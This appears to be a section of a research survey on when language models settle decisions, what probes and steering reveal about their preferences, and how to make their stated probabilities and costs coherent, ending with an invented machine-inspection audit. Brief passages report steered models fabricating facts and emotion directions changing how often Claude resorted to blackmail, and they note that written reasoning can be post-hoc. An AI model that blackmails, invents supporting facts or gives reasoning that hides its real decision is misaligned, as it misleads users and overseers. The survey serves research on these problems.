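An internal estimate may determine a model's choice before the model writes any reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues studied tool calls in two small reasoning models on two benchmarks. Before the first word of reasoning, probes of the models' activations predicted whether the model would call a tool with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. These early predictions matched those made at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

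Steering the model's activations flipped up to 79% of the decisions, while steering along an unrelated direction flipped none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play music. After steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100. Steering flipped more of Qwen's decisions with reasoning than without it.

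This doesn't prove that the choice was final from the start. The researchers kept steering while the model reasoned, so steering could have changed the decision by changing the reasoning. Some prompts also listed no tools, which makes the decision easy to predict from the prompt alone.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that early answers are easiest to predict on questions where reasoning helps least. They tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B:

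| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC of probe before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behavior | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

For the other four models, the probe's AUROC on logical deduction was only 0.69 to 0.78.

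Steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than steering along unrelated directions. The models then often made up facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, or stated correct facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. But in a model trained for reasoning, neither kind of steering changed many answers.

A model can also change its early answer. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model, even though the probe had predicted those answers almost perfectly. As in the experiments that edit reasoning text, a model may follow its reasoning even when it doesn't need it to answer.

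### Choices that form during the reasoning

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found a decision that seemed to form during the model's reasoning. Qwen3-8B read a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, a probe on its activations predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 from a program that used only the text of the conversation. At the end of the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976.

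The low score at the start is more informative than the high score at the end, because by the end the model may have written its conclusion and the probe could be detecting it. Mendi and Bent therefore removed the second half of the reasoning. This changed many decisions, but replacing that half with meaningless filler changed even more, so some of the effect came from disrupting the format. Compared with filler alone, keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions modestly towards the original ones.

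The researchers also trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning. A probe could predict its decision from the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997. The timing of a choice therefore depends on how the model has learned to decide, as well as on the question.

Question difficulty explains much of the remaining disagreement. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read two large models' final answers from their activations much earlier on easy recall questions than on hard science questions. A model may therefore settle an obvious medical case before it writes any costs, and use its written reasoning more when it has to work out which option is better. No experiment cited here tested this on decisions in which the model writes costs.

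### Preferences in the activations

These results concern confidence, which is a probability, so they don't show where utilities come from. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* looked for utilities directly. It fitted utilities to models' choices between tasks, then trained probes to predict them from the models' activations. On new tasks, the predicted and fitted utilities had a correlation of 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 for Qwen 3.5 122B. The correlation stayed above 0.83 when the researchers left a whole topic, such as mathematics, out of the probes' training data.

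The probe seems to track how the model values a task, not only what the task is about. By default, it scored harmful tasks well below harmless ones. When the prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, it scored the harmful tasks higher. The scores from a probe trained on a separate program's summary of the same text didn't shift in this way.

The strongest evidence comes from steering, in which the researchers added the preference direction to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. Gemma chose the first task between about 1% and 99% of the time, depending on which task's tokens they added it to, while a random direction had no effect. This shows that a signal resembling utility can control Gemma's choices, but the signal changes with the persona, so the result doesn't establish a fixed utility scale.

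In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) located directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations and had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to rank higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to rank lower (−0.74). Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering. These ratings came from asking the model what it would prefer, but they also found that emotion directions affected its behavior, including how often it resorted to blackmail.

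### Values that the model doesn't act on

A model can also fail to act on a value that its activations contain. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three models navigate a small grid and shop on a simulated website. They trained probes to identify the better action, which they judged by distance to the goal in the grid and by average later reward on the website.

In 34 to 58% of grid positions, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. In less than 2%, the model chose the best move but the probe did not identify it. On the website, the probe was right and the model wrong in 40 to 44% of cases. However, the probes were trained on the correct answers, so they may have combined facts that the model itself never used to judge which action was better.

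Steering along the probe's direction had little consistent effect. One reason may be that the best direction for detecting a concept isn't the best one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the directions best for detection had weak steering effects and pointed well away from the difference between the groups' average activations.

Luo and colleagues had more success with an edit based on how activations change when an action's value changes. With the edit, Qwen2.5 7B solved 30% of grids, up from 14%, and Qwen2.5 32B solved 68%, up from 59%. Part of the gain may come from a rule that replaced moves into known obstacles with the move the probe rated highest.

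The term "value" can also refer to a probability. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a small set of neurons that predict the expected reward from the model's current position, and used them to predict the model's confidence before it answered. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is the probability of a correct answer.

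None of these studies located the kind of utility that a medical decision needs, such as how much worse it is to miss a heart defect than to do a needless scan. A steering experiment could look for one by trying to change how the model weighs those two errors without changing its estimated probability of a defect. If it worked, the model would start recommending scans at a different level of risk.

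## Methods for making the numbers more dependable

A model's choice may not match the numbers it writes. One remedy is to ask the model only for the numbers and let ordinary software use them to make the choice.

### Letting a program choose

*DeLLMa*, which Liu and colleagues tested mainly on GPT-4 in 2024, divides a decision into four steps. One such decision is a farmer's choice of which fruit to plant next year.

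1. List the states. The model names the unknown factors that matter, such as the weather, and a few possible values for each. A state combines one value of every factor.
2. Forecast them. The model rates each value from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A program converts the words to probabilities and treats the factors as independent.
3. Elicit utilities. The program draws states at random using those probabilities and pairs them with each fruit. The model ranks the pairs in batches, and the program fits utilities to the rankings with the Bradley–Terry method.
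4. Maximize. The program averages the utilities for each fruit and picks the highest.

The researchers gave the model US government data from 2021 on seven fruits and made 120 problems, one for every possible menu of two or more. A choice was correct if that fruit had the highest price times yield on the menu in the following year. DeLLMa chose correctly in 73.3% of the problems, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, chose correctly in 33.3% when asked directly. On similar problems about seven stocks, the figures were 64.2% and 35.0%.

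The 120 fruit problems provide less evidence than 120 independent problems would, because they all depend on one year's results and therefore on a single ranking of seven fruits. Random guessing would solve about 30% of them, and knowing only which fruit came first would solve 63.

In a version with fewer samples, replacing GPT-4's forecasts with equal probabilities lowered accuracy only from 60.0% to 58.3%. Most of GPT-4's gain therefore seems to come from ranking specific outcomes. Those rankings agreed with human preferences 70.4% of the time, while the human judges, who were the paper's authors, agreed with each other 77.5% of the time.

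*DeLLMa* queries the model again for every decision. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) instead uses a solver to work out recurring decisions from estimated probabilities and stated costs, then reuses the solutions.

### Turning a user's words into utilities

Most people have several goals and can't say exactly how much each one matters. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways for a model to choose from a long list using a written description of what someone wants.

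In the first method, the model turns the description into a weight for each feature, such as a flight's price and duration. A program adds up each flight's weighted features and shows the model the flight that scores best. The model then adjusts the weights, and the process repeats. The second method is a tournament, in which the model picks the best option from each of several random batches and then chooses among the winners.

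The researchers used two lists of flights, a list of headphones and a list of 4,938 university exam timetables. For each list, one experienced person described their preferences and ranked the best 11 to 16 options. The weighted sum did best when the person's preferences suited a weighted sum. To measure how well they did, the researchers tried 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the top-scoring option was one the person had ranked. This happened for 34% of the sets on one flight list, but only 0.15% on the timetables.

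A weighted sum can't express a strict limit. If a student refuses to spend more than $100 on headphones, a weighted sum can still rank a $150 pair first if its battery lasts long enough. When the researchers removed the strict requirements from the headphone description, the weighted-sum method made much better choices. The tournament did about equally well with both descriptions.

Four other people also read the descriptions and chose for themselves. Their first choices were often missing from the original person's list, so a description may not contain enough information for any reader to determine someone's utilities.

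*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) addresses problems where each option is expensive to test, such as the dimensions of a car body. In each round, a language model asks the user two questions about the results so far. It uses the answers to judge which result the user would prefer in each of up to 64 pairs. A statistical method called a Gaussian process then estimates each design's utility and the uncertainty of that estimate, which helps choose the next designs to test.

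Across ten test problems, LILO generally found better designs in the early rounds than a method that received the exact utilities of two results per round. One written answer could be as useful as 8 to 16 exact ratings or comparisons, because a remark such as "safety matters more than weight" applies to every design. In runs of 16 rounds, the numerical methods caught up with LILO and sometimes overtook it.

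The system found better designs when the model compared results than when it rated each one from 0 to 1. In three of the test problems, the model's comparisons were 85% accurate in the first round and over 90% accurate later. These figures may be optimistic because the users were simulated by a second language model, which answered questions with a description of the true utility function in its prompt. Real people may be vague or change their minds.

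All these systems are designed so that the numbers influence the decision, which means errors in the numbers influence it too, though a user can inspect and correct the numbers. If the model gives price twice the weight a traveller would, the error affects the score of every flight. LILO's Gaussian process can smooth out random mistakes in the comparisons, but not a consistent overestimate of how much the user cares about safety.

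### Training a model to follow its own probabilities

Some organizations need the model itself to make decisions and may have to use a small one that runs on their own computers. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues tried to train six such models to act on the probabilities they report. The models were versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

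The researchers took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets covering subjects such as loan defaults, machine failures and breast tumors. They combined each case with five pairs of costs, which put the decision threshold at 9.1%, 16.7%, 50%, 83.3% or 90.9%. They also described each decision in eight ways. At a threshold of 9.1%, for example, one prompt offered an intervention that cost 100 and could prevent a loss of 1,100. Another offered a choice between a certain fee of 100 and a payment of 1,100 that depended on the event. Other prompts described insurance or a bet, or said only that one mistake was ten times as bad as the other.

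In one study, researchers asked a language model for the probability of an event five times before mentioning any payoffs, and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they presented the decision and asked for a probability and an action together. This separates the error of changing the probability when only the payoffs are new from the error of choosing an action that doesn't follow from the probability.

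Without training, the models made both errors often. When they answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response, and the larger models did little better than the smaller ones. When they reasoned first, the rate fell to 5 to 8% for three of the larger models but was still 15 to 50% for the smaller ones.

The probabilities also moved when payoffs appeared. The researchers corrected for ordinary variation between answers with the formula

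$$\text{excess}=\sqrt{\text{average change}^2-\text{change expected from noise}^2}$$

If the average change is 20 percentage points and noise alone would produce 12, the excess is 16 points, because the squares are subtracted (20² − 12² = 16²). For direct answers, the models' excess was 16 to 24 points.

Each training target gave the model's own earlier probability, followed by the action that this probability and the stated costs favored. One version of the training used only these short answers, while the other also included worked reasoning that used the probability in the calculation.

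Training on direct answers reduced contradictions for all six models. The improvement carried over to new subjects, where the error rate was at most 3 points higher than on familiar ones for five models and lower for the sixth. It carried over less well to unfamiliar payoff structures. When training left out a whole class of descriptions, such as all bets and trades, 16 to 43% of decisions in that class were still contradictory.

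Training on worked reasoning did better on familiar descriptions, with under 2% of decisions contradictory for three of the larger models. But on entirely unfamiliar classes, three models did worse after this training than they had when only prompted to reason first. They had apparently learned to handle particular kinds of payoff better than they learned the general rule.

Training on direct answers also reduced the excess change in probabilities to between 2 and 12 points. New subjects increased this excess two- to threefold, while new descriptions added at most 2 points.

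The researchers then replaced one or both costs in half of the prompts with irrelevant details of similar length, such as that an intervention takes about 45 minutes. In these prompts, the model had to say which cost was missing and decline to decide. When untrained models answered directly, they identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11 to 43% of cases. After training on direct answers, the smallest Gemma model did so in 85% of cases and the others in at least 93%.

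But models trained for this test made poorer decisions when both costs were present, and 12 to 27% of those decisions contradicted the models' own probabilities. The researchers therefore combined two models. The first checks whether any cost is missing and passes complete problems to the second, which specializes in decisions. This system was the most accurate for five of the six model sizes, getting 88 to 99% of all cases right. For the smallest Gemma model, it came within two points of a single model trained on direct answers.

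"Right" here means coherent rather than accurate. A model that put every student's risk of dropping out at 1% and never intervened would score perfectly on the complete problems, even if a third of the students dropped out. The prompts also supplied the costs, so the models learned to use utilities rather than estimate them. Recognizing a missing cost is still valuable, because a model that asks for the figure is safer than one that makes it up.

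### Using token probabilities

The token probabilities behind a model's choice contain more information than the choice itself. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, rescaled them so that the probabilities of the available options add up to 1:

$$b_j=\frac{P_j}{\sum_k P_k}$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.48 to one brand of diaper, 0.32 to another and 0.20 to tokens that don't name an option. Rescaling the two brands' probabilities to sum to 100% gives 60% and 40%, while a single choice would record only one brand.

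Sun and Zhang proved that the average of $b_j$ over many runs approaches the share of runs in which the model chooses option $j$, if the model samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. They also proved that this average is never noisier than a count of choices, and is usually less noisy.

Using a model's token probabilities instead of counting its choices can reduce the number of runs needed for a precise estimate. In one test, GPT-4o chose between Pampers, Huggies and neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents per diaper, while Pampers cost between 25 and 40. Estimating the effect of price to within 5% took 383 runs at each price by counting choices but only 16 by using token probabilities. With GPT-5.2, token probabilities reduced the number of runs by a factor of about six.

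Fitting a utility in money to the same data, much as in the hotel study, shows that GPT-4o chose as if a Pampers diaper was worth about 5.6 cents more than a Huggies one.

When Sun and Zhang asked GPT-4o to state its choice probabilities instead, its answers differed markedly from its actual choices. Token probabilities are therefore a better way to predict what the model will choose. The study compared them with the model's own behavior, so they don't show what parents would choose.

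The method also saves less when a model's choice is already fixed before it names an option, as it may be after long reasoning. The source of the probability matters too, because, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes, first-token probabilities don't measure the answer a model gives after reasoning.

It's less clear that token probabilities help when estimating the probability of an event, such as a machine failure. In the test by Li and colleagues, the probability Qwen gave to "yes" as its first word was much less consistent than the probability it wrote. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that either measure can look better, depending on how researchers compare them.

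Another option is to combine written confidence with token probabilities. Suppose a model is asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and it assigns a probability of 0.6 to writing "8", 0.3 to "7" and 0.1 to "9". The weighted average is 7.8, which is more precise than the single digit it would write. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that this kind of average distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better than written confidence did, and clearly better than ordinary token probabilities.

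### Penalizing inconsistent answers

A model's inconsistency can also be used to train it. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes generating artificial choice problems and penalizing a model when its answers break the rules of rational choice. The method requires only a measure of how far the model's responses are from fitting a single set of probabilities or utilities, so the problems don't need known correct answers.

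For probabilities, the penalty is the largest profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model, per dollar staked:

$$L(p)=\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\;\min_{\omega}\;\sum_i b_i\bigl(1_i(\omega)-p_i\bigr)$$

Here $p_i$ is the reported probability of event $i$, and $b_i$ is the gambler's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. The term $1_i(\omega)$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in state $\omega$ and 0 otherwise.

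In an example from *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), a model put the chance of a small fall in a stock's price at 40.00%, the chance of a small rise at 38.33%, and the chance of one or the other at 81.67%. The first two add up to only 78.33%. A gambler who bets on the small fall, on the small rise, and against "one or the other", with a third of a dollar at stake on each bet, gains 1.1 cents whatever happens.

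For utilities, the test uses purchases made within a budget. Suppose a model has $10 to spend. When apples cost $1 and loaves $2, it buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. When apples cost $2 and loaves $1, it buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each time, it could have bought the other bundle for $8 and spent the other $2 on more food. If more food is always better, no utility function can explain both choices. Here the penalty is 0.2, because the contradiction disappears only if the test excludes alternatives that cost at least 80% of the budget.

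A third test has the model divide money among investments that pay off in different states of the world, and checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function can explain all the choices. If the penalty is zero in any of these tests, no other test of the same answers could show that they break the rules that test checks. Andrews would also word each problem in several ways and penalize a model whose answers change with the wording.

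Andrews reports no training experiments. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained models with a similar penalty applied to probabilities, and contradictions between statements and their negations fell about a hundredfold. But half of the runs ended with uninformative answers. This is a risk because a model that answers 50% to every question never contradicts itself about an event and its opposite. Adding a calibration term to training fixed the problem without reducing accuracy on the task. In a model with 7 billion parameters, however, the contradictions nearly vanished partly because the model had become almost certain of most of its answers.

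A model's utilities can also be coherent but wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Andrews therefore proposes the penalties only as an addition to other training signals.

Coherence may be a useful sign of accuracy. Among the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested on stock returns, the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate. But the guaranteed profit from exploiting a model's incoherence varied about a hundredfold, from 0.2 to 19.9 cents per dollar, while Brier scores, which measure forecast error, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. A large gain in coherence may therefore bring only a small gain in accuracy.

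### A worked audit

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can check whether a decision depends on unstable numbers. In this invented example, a factory manager is deciding whether to stop a machine for inspection this week. The manager knows from the accounts that a needless inspection costs $2,000. The manager asks a model to estimate the chance that the machine will fail without an inspection, and how much worse a breakdown would be than an inspection that prevented it.

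The manager starts by asking each question ten times in separate conversations. The model's estimates range from 11 to 13% for the chance of failure and from $18,000 to $22,000 for the loss. The threshold for inspecting is highest at the lowest loss, where it is 10%, so every combination favors inspection. The manager would not have seen this spread after asking only once, and such spreads can be wide. When Kumaran and colleagues had a model rate its confidence in the same answers in two separate runs, the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.63.

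Next, the manager rewords the questions without changing the facts, asks each version ten times and averages the answers. The averages now range from 10 to 15% and from $16,000 to $24,000. At 10% and $16,000, the expected cost is 0.9 × $2,000 = $1,800 for inspecting and 0.1 × $16,000 = $1,600 for waiting, so waiting is now the better choice.

The manager then asks for the same numbers in a different way. The model gives the machine a 92% chance of getting through the week, which implies an 8% chance of failure. To estimate the loss, the manager asks whether a breakdown would be worse than four needless inspections, then five, then six. The model rates them about equal at six, which implies a loss of $12,000.

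The last step is to calculate the better action across the whole range of answers:

| Chance of failure | Loss of $12,000 | Loss of $16,000 | Loss of $20,000 | Loss of $24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Wait | Wait | Wait | Inspect |
| 10% | Wait | Wait | Inspect | Inspect |
| 12% | Wait | Inspect | Inspect | Inspect |
| 15% | Inspect | Inspect | Inspect | Inspect |

The recommendation changes within the range, so the model's numbers don't settle the decision. Ten of the 16 cells favor inspection, but the combinations aren't equally likely, so inspection doesn't necessarily have a 10 in 16 chance of being right. The manager can still use the table to compare the possible mistakes. Inspecting would cost an expected $880 more than waiting if the true values are 8% and $12,000, while waiting would cost an expected $1,900 more than inspecting if they are 15% and $24,000. If the manager can't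 learn anything else, inspecting is the more cautious choice.

If the model makes the recommendation itself, the manager should also check that it uses the numbers. If the prompt states a 12% chance of failure, the model's advice should change from waiting to inspecting when the stated loss passes about $14,700. If it recommends inspection at all four losses in the table, the loss isn't determining its advice. The manager can also restate the trade-off as a threshold or a bet, as Smolin and Wilder did, and see whether the advice stays the same. Removing the $2,000 cost from the prompt tests whether the model detects that a cost is missing.

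The manager should replace the model's estimates with real figures where possible, because the answers could all have shared the same error even if every one had favored inspection. Suppose the manager calculates from repair invoices and lost orders that a breakdown costs $25,000. The threshold is then 7.4%. Every probability the model gave is higher than that, so the manager should inspect the machine.
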